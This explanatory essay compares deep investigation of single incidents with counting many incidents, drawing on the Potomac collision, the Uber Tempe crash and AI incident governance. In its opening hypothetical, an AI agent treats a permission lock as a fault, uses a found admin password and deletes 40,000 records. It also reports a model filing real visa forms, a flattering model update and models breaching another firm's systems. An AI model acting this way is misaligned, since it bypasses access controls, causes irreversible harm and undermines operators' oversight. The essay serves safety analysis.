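# Investigating single AI incidents in depth or counting many: which gives earlier warning

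## Two ways to learn from an incident

Incident analysis means studying failures in order to prevent later ones. Industries do this in two main ways. In an in-depth investigation, a team reconstructs one event, its causes and the conditions behind them, and then makes recommendations. To produce trend statistics, analysts log many failures in a common format and compare the counts or rates over time or between groups. Aviation uses both. Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, and NASA runs a system through which pilots report flights that nearly went wrong.

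Versions of both approaches are emerging for artificial intelligence (AI). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) calls them single-incident causal analysis and aggregate cross-incident analysis. A regulator with a limited budget has to decide how much of each to fund, and that decision depends largely on which gives earlier warning.

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself with software tools) to remove duplicate entries from its customer records. The agent reaches a table it has no permission to change. It searches the company's files, finds an old administrator password, logs in with it and deletes 40,000 records, most of which were not duplicates. The company restores them from a backup two days later, but loses many orders in the meantime.

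An investigator would start with the transcript, which records the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. Suppose the transcript shows that the database returned the same error message for "locked" as for "temporarily unavailable", and that the agent described the lock in its reasoning as a fault to get around. Staff admit that they left the password in the file three years ago. The model's developer tells the investigator, when asked, that a recent round of training rewarded agents for finishing stalled tasks. These findings suggest changing the error message, removing the password and adjusting the training. The investigation takes four months and covers one night at one wholesaler.

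A database editor can record an incident from a news story in perhaps ten minutes. The editor enters the date, the sector, "AI agent" and "loss of data", and the year's total for agents that destroyed data goes from 11 to 12. The entry contains nothing about passwords or error messages. But if last year's total was 4, somebody should ask what changed, and if eight of the 12 incidents involve the same developer's model, that developer is the first one to ask. The investigator could not have found the increase or the link to one developer from a single case.

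### The terms

Here, an *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside what its operators intended. The wholesaler's bad night meets both criteria, while a real case from 2026 meets only the second. The AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing, unable to load a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

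Other people define incidents differently, which affects every total. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm" events, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act both define incidents by harm that occurred. So one total could include the visa applications and another leave them out, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

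A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the old password had expired, the wholesaler's agent would have attempted the deletion and failed, which would have been a near miss. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete sequence of events, in which one more event would have produced an accident.

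A *precursor* is an earlier, milder event that shares some of its causes with a later accident. For example, the agent might have used the same password a month before, only to read a table, and nobody minded because the resulting report was correct. The space shuttle Challenger is the standard real example. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how people recognised, after a failed O-ring (a rubber seal in the booster rocket) destroyed the shuttle in 1986, that O-rings had partly failed on a number of earlier occasions. Strictly, an event can be called a precursor only in hindsight, because nobody knows before the accident which of the month's oddities will turn out to share its causes.

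*Exposure*, or the denominator, is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, such as flights, doses or model runs. Accounting for it can reverse the conclusion drawn from a count. If the 4 deletions last year came from 200,000 agent runs and the 12 this year came from 2 million, deletions tripled while the rate fell from 2 to 0.6 per 100,000 runs.

An *early warning* is information about a danger that arrives in time for people to act before serious harm occurs or recurs. The investigator's finding about error messages came too late for the wholesaler, but it is an early warning to every other firm that runs the same agent, if it reaches them.

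### Can it happen, why, and how often

Someone who asks for "early insight" may want to know whether a kind of failure can happen, why it happens, or how often.

One good example is enough to show that something can happen, such as a model under test filing papers with the State Department. This requires neither a trend nor a four-month investigation, but someone has to notice the event, see that it matters and write it down, and often that doesn't happen. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York that controllers did not report because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. A study of airlines with data from 1990 to 2007, summarised by Georgetown University, found that airlines learn from near misses only when the event falls into a category that people recognise and already associate with accidents.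 This makes it harder to get early warning of a new danger, which has no category yet.

Investigators ask why an incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar harms. One arose from unexpected braking, the other from a misread stop sign. A database could easily record both as collisions with the same technical cause, and an engineer who had only the database would not know which part to fix. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story rather than a single data point, an idea it takes from *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991). The Foundation's reason is that commercial flying has become so safe that an industry which waits for accidents will seldom learn anything.

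Investigations can also stop producing new lessons, though. *Closing investigations*, a study of patient-safety inquiries in England's National Health Service, found that national rules tied investigations to harmful outcomes, so hospital staff kept investigating common events that they already understood. One participant counted 44 reports on pressure ulcers in a single year, often with the same five or six contributing factors. After about ten such reports, it would probably have been more useful to track whether the ulcers were becoming rarer.

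Answering that question requires a count of consistently recorded events and an exposure figure. Tamuz describes a trade-off. Automatic surveillance, such as the computers that log every loss of separation between aircraft, gives reliable tallies but little information about causes. Voluntary reports are rich in detail, but their number rises and falls with people's incentives to file. NASA accordingly states that its aviation reports cannot show total frequency or a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out. Analysts who read the same reports as stories did learn that drinking coffee in the cockpit could be a lethal distraction, and a rule against such distractions followed.

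Even a good count can mislead people who don't understand the mechanism behind it. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank and struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs existed, or about four in five. This record reassured NASA's engineers and managers because the shuttles kept returning safely, and they came to regard foam strikes as normal. In 2003 a piece of foam pierced the left wing of the shuttle Columbia, and the crew died on re-entry. Ten years earlier, two risk analysts had traced the sequence from loose foam to burn-through and concluded that it deserved attention.

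### Why frontier AI strains both methods

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that California, New York and Illinois require published safety frameworks only from the largest of them, those with over $500 million in annual revenue and models that take a great deal of computing power to train. With so few companies, counts of serious incidents stay small, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If such incidents happen at random, at a steady average of three a year, nearly one year in five will have five or more, and about one in five will have one or none. A regulator could therefore see the total rise or fall sharply even though the danger had not changed.

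Some researchers think this picture is too narrow. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that in June University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. On their view, there are plenty of incidents to count. They are probably right about agents in general, but counting helps less with the rare events that only the most capable models can cause, most of which would begin inside a handful of companies.

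Frontier developers replace their leading models within months, so by the time enough runs have accumulated for a steady incident rate, customers are already leaving the model it describes. An airliner type, by contrast, stays in service for decades, so last year's accident rate is a fair guide to next year's. Replacing models quickly also makes investigation harder, since rerunning an incident requires the same model version in the same software environment, as Ezell and colleagues explain.

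Then there is the evidence, which the developer holds. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator of an agent incident needs:

- activity logs, including the prompts, the model's reasoning and its actions
- documentation of the system and of recent changes to it
- records of the tools that the agent used and what those tools returned

A complete log preserves every step of an AI incident, whereas fire and impact destroy the wreckage of an aircraft. Ezell and colleagues caution, however, that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Outsiders rarely see the log, and it may not last. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Public databases rely mostly on news articles, which contain none of this evidence. LaRoche adds that the state laws require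 developers to report certain incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or which evidence developers must keep.

Counting depends just as heavily on the developer, because undisclosed incidents can't be counted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test. Developers then went looking and, according to Matias and Zhang, quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise that summer, much of it because people were searching.

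A frontier AI model runs in many copies that share exactly the same flaws, whereas two pilots who make the same mistake arrive at it separately. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering, and the change reached users everywhere. OpenAI, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, explained that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. The next month, a single edit to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused it to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

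Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one model's repeated failure counts as one incident or many. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools several public databases, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident and includes later lawsuits and fines in it. When in doubt, it keeps records separate, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate whereas a wrong merge erases an incident. That rule is sensible for cataloguing incidents, but the difficulty remains for statistical estimates, because ten thousand failures from one flaw give about as much information on how often flaws arise as one failure does.

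Investigators who explain a failure in one copy of a model have gone a long way towards explaining it in all of them, and the developer can correct the copies together. But there may be less warning. In aviation, a precursor at one airline may come weeks before the accident at another. When millions of people receive a model on the same morning, the first sign of trouble and most of the harm may come on the same day.

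### Judging a case by its dates

After an incident, it is easy to claim that a method "would have caught it". The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a set of case studies of hazards to health and the environment, is a better precedent. The agency asked each contributor to identify when the early warnings came and to analyse how people used the information, or failed to. It dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898.

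The same test applies to incidents of every kind: what did somebody know, how and when did they learn it, and what did they do about it? On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early, and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, in October, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which promptly alerted all its pilots on the basis of that one report. The TWA crew never heard about it because the airlines had no channel for sharing such warnings. The discovery of this gap led to NASA's reporting system.

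The last part of the test often decides the result. NASA's analysts later noticed from pilots' reports that skilled crews were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. Tamuz records that the finding did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US flying, and that nobody took corrective action until several accidents had happened. The analysts had detected the danger, so it would be wrong to count this as a failure of detection.

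Both stories are limited as evidence because people found them by starting from an accident and working backwards. The National Academy of Engineering's committee warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an accident as having been highly likely once it has occurred. Few people write up alarming reports that led nowhere, so such histories cannot show how many false alarms a regulator would have had to investigate. A method therefore gets credit for a warning only if a document written at the time pointed to the danger that later came true, and the warning dates from that document.

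## The 2025 midair collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. The NTSB investigated for a year and, early on, obtained existing flight records showing that airliners and helicopters had passed close to each other near the airport thousands of times. The case combines an exhaustive investigation with a very large count, and most of the dates are documented.

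### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from 445 a fiscal year earlier, according to its budget request for 2027. They cover aviation, railways, shipping, pipelines and some road crashes, including a few with automated cars. They receive more than 1,300 new domestic accident and incident cases each year and assist with about 450 abroad. Most cases get modest treatment. In 2025 the agency sent staff to 242 domestic investigations and adopted 1,436 reports but issued only 131 new recommendations, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

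The full process, used for major accidents, starts with the go-team, specialists on call to leave for the site within hours. Each specialist takes one subject, such as air traffic control or human performance, and forms a group to investigate it. The Washington investigation had 13 groups, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an article for the airline pilots' union.

The groups include people from the parties, the NTSB's term for the companies, unions and agencies involved in the accident. An airline or manufacturer knows its aircraft better than a small agency can, so its experts help gather and check the facts. The parties may also submit their own view of the cause. But NTSB staff write the analysis, and the agency's five presidentially appointed board members vote on the conclusions. The weakness is that many of these experts work for organisations that may have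 contributed to the accident.

The law lets investigators enter the site, take wreckage and recorders, and subpoena documents and witnesses, but these powers did not guarantee cooperation from another government agency. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeatedly failed to provide information or gave incomplete answers, sometimes after agreeing to provide the information. The investigation examined the FAA both as the regulator of US flying and as the operator of the control towers.

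The NTSB puts evidence in a public docket, which ran to more than 19,000 pages in this case (NTSB, 2026). In a complicated investigation, the agency may also question witnesses in public. It did so here for 33 hours over three days in the summer of 2025, and had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates because of concern that the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

The board then meets in public to vote on the probable cause and on nonbinding recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply to recommendations addressed to it but can refuse them. The NTSB cannot regulate or punish anyone, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. These limits are meant to let people explain what went wrong without incriminating themselves, and proposals for an AI investigation board often borrow them. The board's conclusions can still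 be harsh. The first cause it named for this collision was the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach.

### From the collision to the recommendations

American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita with 64 people on board, was approaching the main runway when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, whose approach crosses the river. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south on Helicopter Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank. The maximum altitude on that part of the route was 200 feet.

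One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. He told the helicopter crew about the jet, and they replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes pilots responsible for avoiding an aircraft they can see. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, so the crew could have been looking at the wrong one. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The aircraft collided at an altitude of about 278 feet.

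The investigators would have blamed the crew or the controller if they had stopped there, but they also worked out how much room the route left between helicopters and jets. A helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the shoreline would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path to runway 33, and closer if it strayed further over the water. Three pilots from the Army battalion that flew there told investigators they had assumed that keeping to the published altitude kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had never designed the routes to do that. The investigators also found that the Army had not made its pilots aware of how inaccurate their helicopters' altimeters could be.

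The investigation ruled out some plausible explanations, including a staff shortage. NTSB chair Homendy explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that the tower had enough staff that night to give helicopters their own controller, but the supervisor had kept the positions combined.

On March 11, 2025, 41 days after the collision and before it had finished its full analysis, the NTSB (2025) called the arrangement "an intolerable risk to aviation safety" and urged the FAA to keep helicopters away when aircraft were using runway 33. The FAA had imposed temporary restrictions immediately after the accident, and three days after the urgent recommendation it removed that stretch of Route 4 from the chart. The board approved its 74 findings and 50 recommendations on January 27, 2026, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac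 River in Washington* (2026).

### What the flight records contained

The best-known number in the case also came out on March 11 (Michigan Public, 2025). Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The final report has the same figure. That is about 13 a day, or one for every 62 of the 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the period.

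Few of these encounters were near-collisions. The count comes from radar tracks, which do not indicate whether the pilots had each other in sight and were passing legally. In 85 cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and less than 200 feet vertically, or roughly one operation in 11,000. (The final report's table gives this share as 0.004%, but the arithmetic comes to 0.009%.)

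Other records covered the same hazard, and the NTSB collected them. They differ enormously in size.

| Record | What it counted near the airport | Period | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's voluntary reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 1988–2024 | 33 | under 0.1 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports to company programmes | The same | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
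| Controllers' mandatory reports | The same | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Army near-miss reports | Any near miss | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Cockpit alarms ordering pilots to manoeuvre | Alarms set off by a helicopter | 2021–2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Radar tracks | Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Radar tracks | Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |

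The Army's count of zero is the least believable entry. Military flights made up about 79% of the helicopter traffic on these routes in the 13 months to January 2025, and Army pilots had a near-miss tool but hardly used it. At the tower, a former quality specialist told investigators that managers often discouraged reports of lost separation because the reports made the facility "look bad".

### NASA's reporting system

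The first row of the table comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA and NASA set up in 1976 after the TWA crash near Dulles. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports. NASA runs the system so that the FAA never learns who filed a report, and federal rules forbid the FAA to use the reports in enforcement. Experts read each report for hazards and alert the relevant authorities to anything critical. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details, code the merged report and add it to a public database.

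Filing is voluntary, so the reports cannot measure frequency or trends, as NASA warns. The NTSB adds that pilots may not notice a close encounter, or may think it normal because they had the other aircraft in sight. In this case NASA's database held 33 reports over 37 years, fewer than one a year, while radar picked up several hundred encounters a month under a looser definition. Anyone who used the number of reports to judge how often close encounters happened would have thought the problem negligible.

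As descriptions, though, they were remarkably good. NTSB staff read 13 of the reports, from 2010 to 2024, and found several of the conditions that they were now finding in the collision. Controllers described the difficulty of working airplanes and helicopters at once. Pilots described helicopters above their prescribed altitude, and one told of swerving to avoid a helicopter at about 400 feet on the way to runway 33. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot who had just passed about 300 feet above an unannounced helicopter wrote: "Need to have better separation for DCA traffic on the river visual". (DCA is the airport's code, and the river visual is an approach to a different runway.)

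### Who had the data, and why no alarm followed

The FAA had nearly all of this information. The 15,214 figure came from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that the FAA oversees and the contractor MITRE runs. It pools radar tracks, flight-recorder data and safety reports from more than 250 participants to find hazards before an accident. ASIAS analysts checked collision risk at airports across the country and did not single out Washington.

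Part of the reason is what they measured. The cockpit alarm in the table tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. Between 2020 and 2025 it sounded 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Washington, against a national average of 21.7. By that measure the airport was fairly ordinary, ranking 114th of 257. But designers had switched off these alarms for aircraft descending below 900 feet, because they would sound too often near the ground. A jet about to collide with a helicopter at 200 or 300 feet got no such order, so the encounter was not counted.

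The airport-wide totals also obscured helicopter traffic because the analysts had not counted it separately. Runway 33 was easy to overlook in these totals because it took only about 7% of arrivals when aircraft were landing towards the north.

A second FAA system came closer to giving a warning. It automatically scans radar data, scores each encounter for risk and sends the worst to reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it sent them 874 encounters from the area around the airport. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period.

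Outsiders had much less information. The airline that operated flight 5342 reviewed its own pilots' reports and alarms but had no access to the radar-based measures. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. Helicopter operators generally did not know when they had set off an alarm in an airliner, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The NTSB could not have searched ASIAS data for warning signs before the collision, because a 2012 agreement lets it request the data only in connection with specific airline accidents and only if the programme's board approves.

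Such secrecy is meant to encourage organisations to share data. Warren Randolph, the NTSB's acting head of aviation safety, argued in November 2026 that they do so only if they trust that the data will not lead to enforcement against them (AIN, *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety*, 2026). But secrecy also limits who can examine the data, which is a problem when the people with access are not asking the right question.

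### Would the count have warned anyone?

The case for counting is stronger than the FAA's failure suggests, because controllers at the airport tower did use the data before the accident. In 2022, their informal helicopter working group drew on reports from the automatic scoring system to propose marking three "hotspots" for collision risk on the helicopter chart. One was the point where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33, and the aircraft later collided there.

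The FAA's charting office received the request in 2023. It made other changes that the group wanted but refused the hotspots, saying the term applied to "ground or surface movement". The request meets the test of a document that pointed to the danger at least a year before the collision. However, marking the chart would not have moved the route, so it might not have saved flight 5342.

The controllers formed the group in 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same place. Members told investigators that they formally proposed moving Route 4 away from the river soon afterwards, and that others raised the idea again over the years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain documents of these requests or of any reply, so this account relies on what members remembered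 after the accident. The FAA does have a record of the 2013 near miss. On this evidence, a single event drew the controllers' attention to the right stretch of river about nine years before they had data to support their concern.

The opposite view, which has some merit, is that the number means something only because investigators knew after the accident which encounters to count. The 15,214 depends on the distances chosen to define a close encounter. The FAA had no standard definition, so nobody could say whether 390 a month was unusual for an airport with so many helicopters. An average over 39 months also doesn't show whether the danger was growing. A manager shown the figure in 2023 could have replied that all those aircraft had landed safely. NASA came to accept foam strikes on the space shuttle by roughly the same reasoning.

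Before the collision, the FAA already defined a near midair collision partly by a distance of less than 500 feet. Radar data the FAA extracted for the investigation show 348 encounters at 500 feet or less between airliners and helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 from 2018 to February 2025, an average of 5.6 a month. The same data show that 260 of 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4 in a recent 13-month period exceeded the ceiling at least once. Anyone with access could have run both queries years earlier, but nobody did so routinely. When the tower's controllers brought similar evidence, the charting office treated it as a question of terminology.

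A count would therefore have shown where aircraft were coming too close and roughly how often. It would not have explained why pilots trusted an altitude limit that left them only 75 feet of separation, or why their altimeters let them exceed it without knowing. The investigation explained both and created pressure to act, but only after 67 people had died. A full reconstruction of the 2013 near miss would probably have uncovered much of this before anyone died.

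The annual review that FAA rules required for every helicopter chart might also have worked as a safeguard. Even without incident reports, a reviewer who drew the runway's glide path over Route 4 could have seen how little room there was between the two. The FAA could not produce a record of any such review for the Washington chart.

### The dispute over the recommendations

One of the NTSB's 50 recommendations asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of such encounters and their locations, which would solve the counting problem. In April 2025 the FAA used existing data to look for conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes, and found hazards. The FAA left Washington for a separate review, which the NTSB had not received when it finished its report.

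The political fight was mostly about equipment. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out. It has not required ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB had argued for ADS-B In since 2008. On November 6, 2024, twelve weeks before the collision, the FAA again declined to extend its rules when it replied to a recommendation about sightseeing aircraft. The NTSB's simulation suggests that ADS-B In with spoken alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and given the helicopter's direction and distance. The warning they got, about 20 seconds before impact, was only "Traffic, traffic".

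The recommendations are not binding, so their supporters went to Congress. The Senate's ROTOR Act included ADS-B In. The House's rival ALERT Act did not at first require it in the way the NTSB wanted, and on February 26, 2026, the NTSB told House leaders that it could not support the bill. The sponsors met with the agency over several weeks and rewrote the text. A month after its objection, the agency accepted in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new version would address its recommendations.

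Both chambers passed bills, but the bills differed. In July the NTSB was still pressing lawmakers to reconcile them, as Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. By November 17, according to Funk (2026) in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, negotiators had agreed on rules for civilian aircraft but not for military ones, even though the collision involved an Army helicopter.

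The four committees involved announced a final agreement on December 7, which Congress still had to vote on. It covers military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, with an exception for high-security missions, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The deadline for fitting ADS-B In would be 2031, according to Blair's *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash* (2026). That is 23 years after the NTSB told the FAA in writing that the equipment would make an "immediate and substantial contribution to safety".

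## The 2018 Uber test-car death and crash counts for automated vehicles

Automated driving is the only field of AI in which US agencies both investigate single failures in depth and require companies to report crashes. The NTSB selects a few road crashes for full investigation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and acts on defects, collects the companies' reports. It has required them since 2021, three years after a death in Tempe, Arizona, that the NTSB investigated second by second.

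### The last six seconds

On March 18, 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV driving itself around a test route in Tempe struck a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. She died at the scene. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with a developmental automated driving system, meaning software and sensors that did all the driving on routes mapped in advance. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

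The road had no crosswalk at that point. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the system then classified her and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
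|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

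The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, normally continues along it. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object newly classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software assumed it was standing still. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the neighbouring lane.

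The software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Even if it had classified her as a pedestrian once, it would have needed several consistent classifications in a row to infer from her movement that she was crossing.

The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. Uber included the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for nothing. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely within Uber's limit of about 0.7 g. It no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel with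 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car and a motorised dummy with a bicycle, and found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

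### Why the car depended on one operator

With the braking limited in this way, the operator was the main protection. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB worked out that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the collision. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

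It also asked why Uber had relied on her attention. Research on automation consistently finds that people monitor machines badly, and worse when the machines rarely fail. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more test cars.

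Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. The group employed over 1,000 people and had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of the testing.

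Uber made safety changes before the final report came out, 20 months after the crash. Investigators raised safety problems in meetings with the company, which also commissioned an outside review. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had put the second operator back and left Volvo's braking on. It had also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

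Other developers had to rely on the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, and to evaluate each one. By then, 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

### Did Uber's own records point to the danger?

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars that were driving themselves, not including the Tempe crash.

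In 33 of the 37 incidents, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times in a sideswipe. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped test car. In the other two, one test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and another hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. No test car had hit a pedestrian.

So the log contained no clear sign of this failure, and it may have drawn attention to the opposite problem. A manager who read of 25 rear-end crashes would probably have worried that the cars braked too readily, and Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent needless hard braking. This connection is conjecture, since the NTSB does not link the rear-end crashes to the pause, and drivers often run into the back of ordinary cars too. The crash into the bent post is the closest to a precursor, because the software failed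 to avoid an object partly in its lane, but the report gives no cause for that crash.

The road's own record was no more help. Over ten years it showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch.

Uber had a more useful count in its disciplinary files. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked videos of operators identified 18 who had broken the rule against phone use. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. These records predate the crash and concern one of its main causes, so they qualify as an early warning. But managers usually checked the videos only after somebody reported a possible violation, and they kept records only of checks that found one. Uber therefore could not have told whether the 18 came from something like 20 checks, which would suggest that most operators used their phones, or 2,000, which would suggest that a small minority did. Investigators also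 found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the videos of the operator involved in the crash.

The software fault probably left traces too. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The cars recorded how they classified each object. A search for objects whose class kept changing, or for every time the one-second pause began, might well have exposed the problem before anyone died. The FAA could have run a similar search on its radar data for the Potomac. Uber's incident log covered collisions and vandalism, and hardly any of those involved how the software handled pedestrians.

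The NTSB had already found that a driver paid too little attention and relied too much on his car's automation when it investigated a May 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. In autumn 2017 it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting whether a driver was engaged. The recommendation did not go to Uber because Uber was testing more ambitious automation, while the six companies sold cars with driver assistance. That same autumn, Uber removed the second operator from its cars.

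### The order to report crashes

In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, the kind of technology Uber was testing, or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA explained in a 2026 filing that it wants the data because common patterns across crashes may reveal a defect.

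The deadlines have changed several times. Originally, companies had one day to report a crash in which a vehicle needed towing or an air bag deployed. NHTSA (2021) said the one-day report gave prompt notice of a crash that might need immediate follow-up, while a second report, due at ten days, gave companies time to gather the details. The second amendment, which took effect on May 15, 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of an "engaged" system, according to Walters and Watkins (2023), two lawyers who summarised it for clients. A third amendment simplified the requirements to reduce the burden on companies.

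The order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office as a collection of information. In 2026 NHTSA announced that it would seek a three-year extension, but it later asked for reinstatement instead, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported the extension.

Companies' crash totals are hard to compare, mainly because the order requires them to report crashes but not miles driven. A company with many crashes may simply have driven much further than its rivals.

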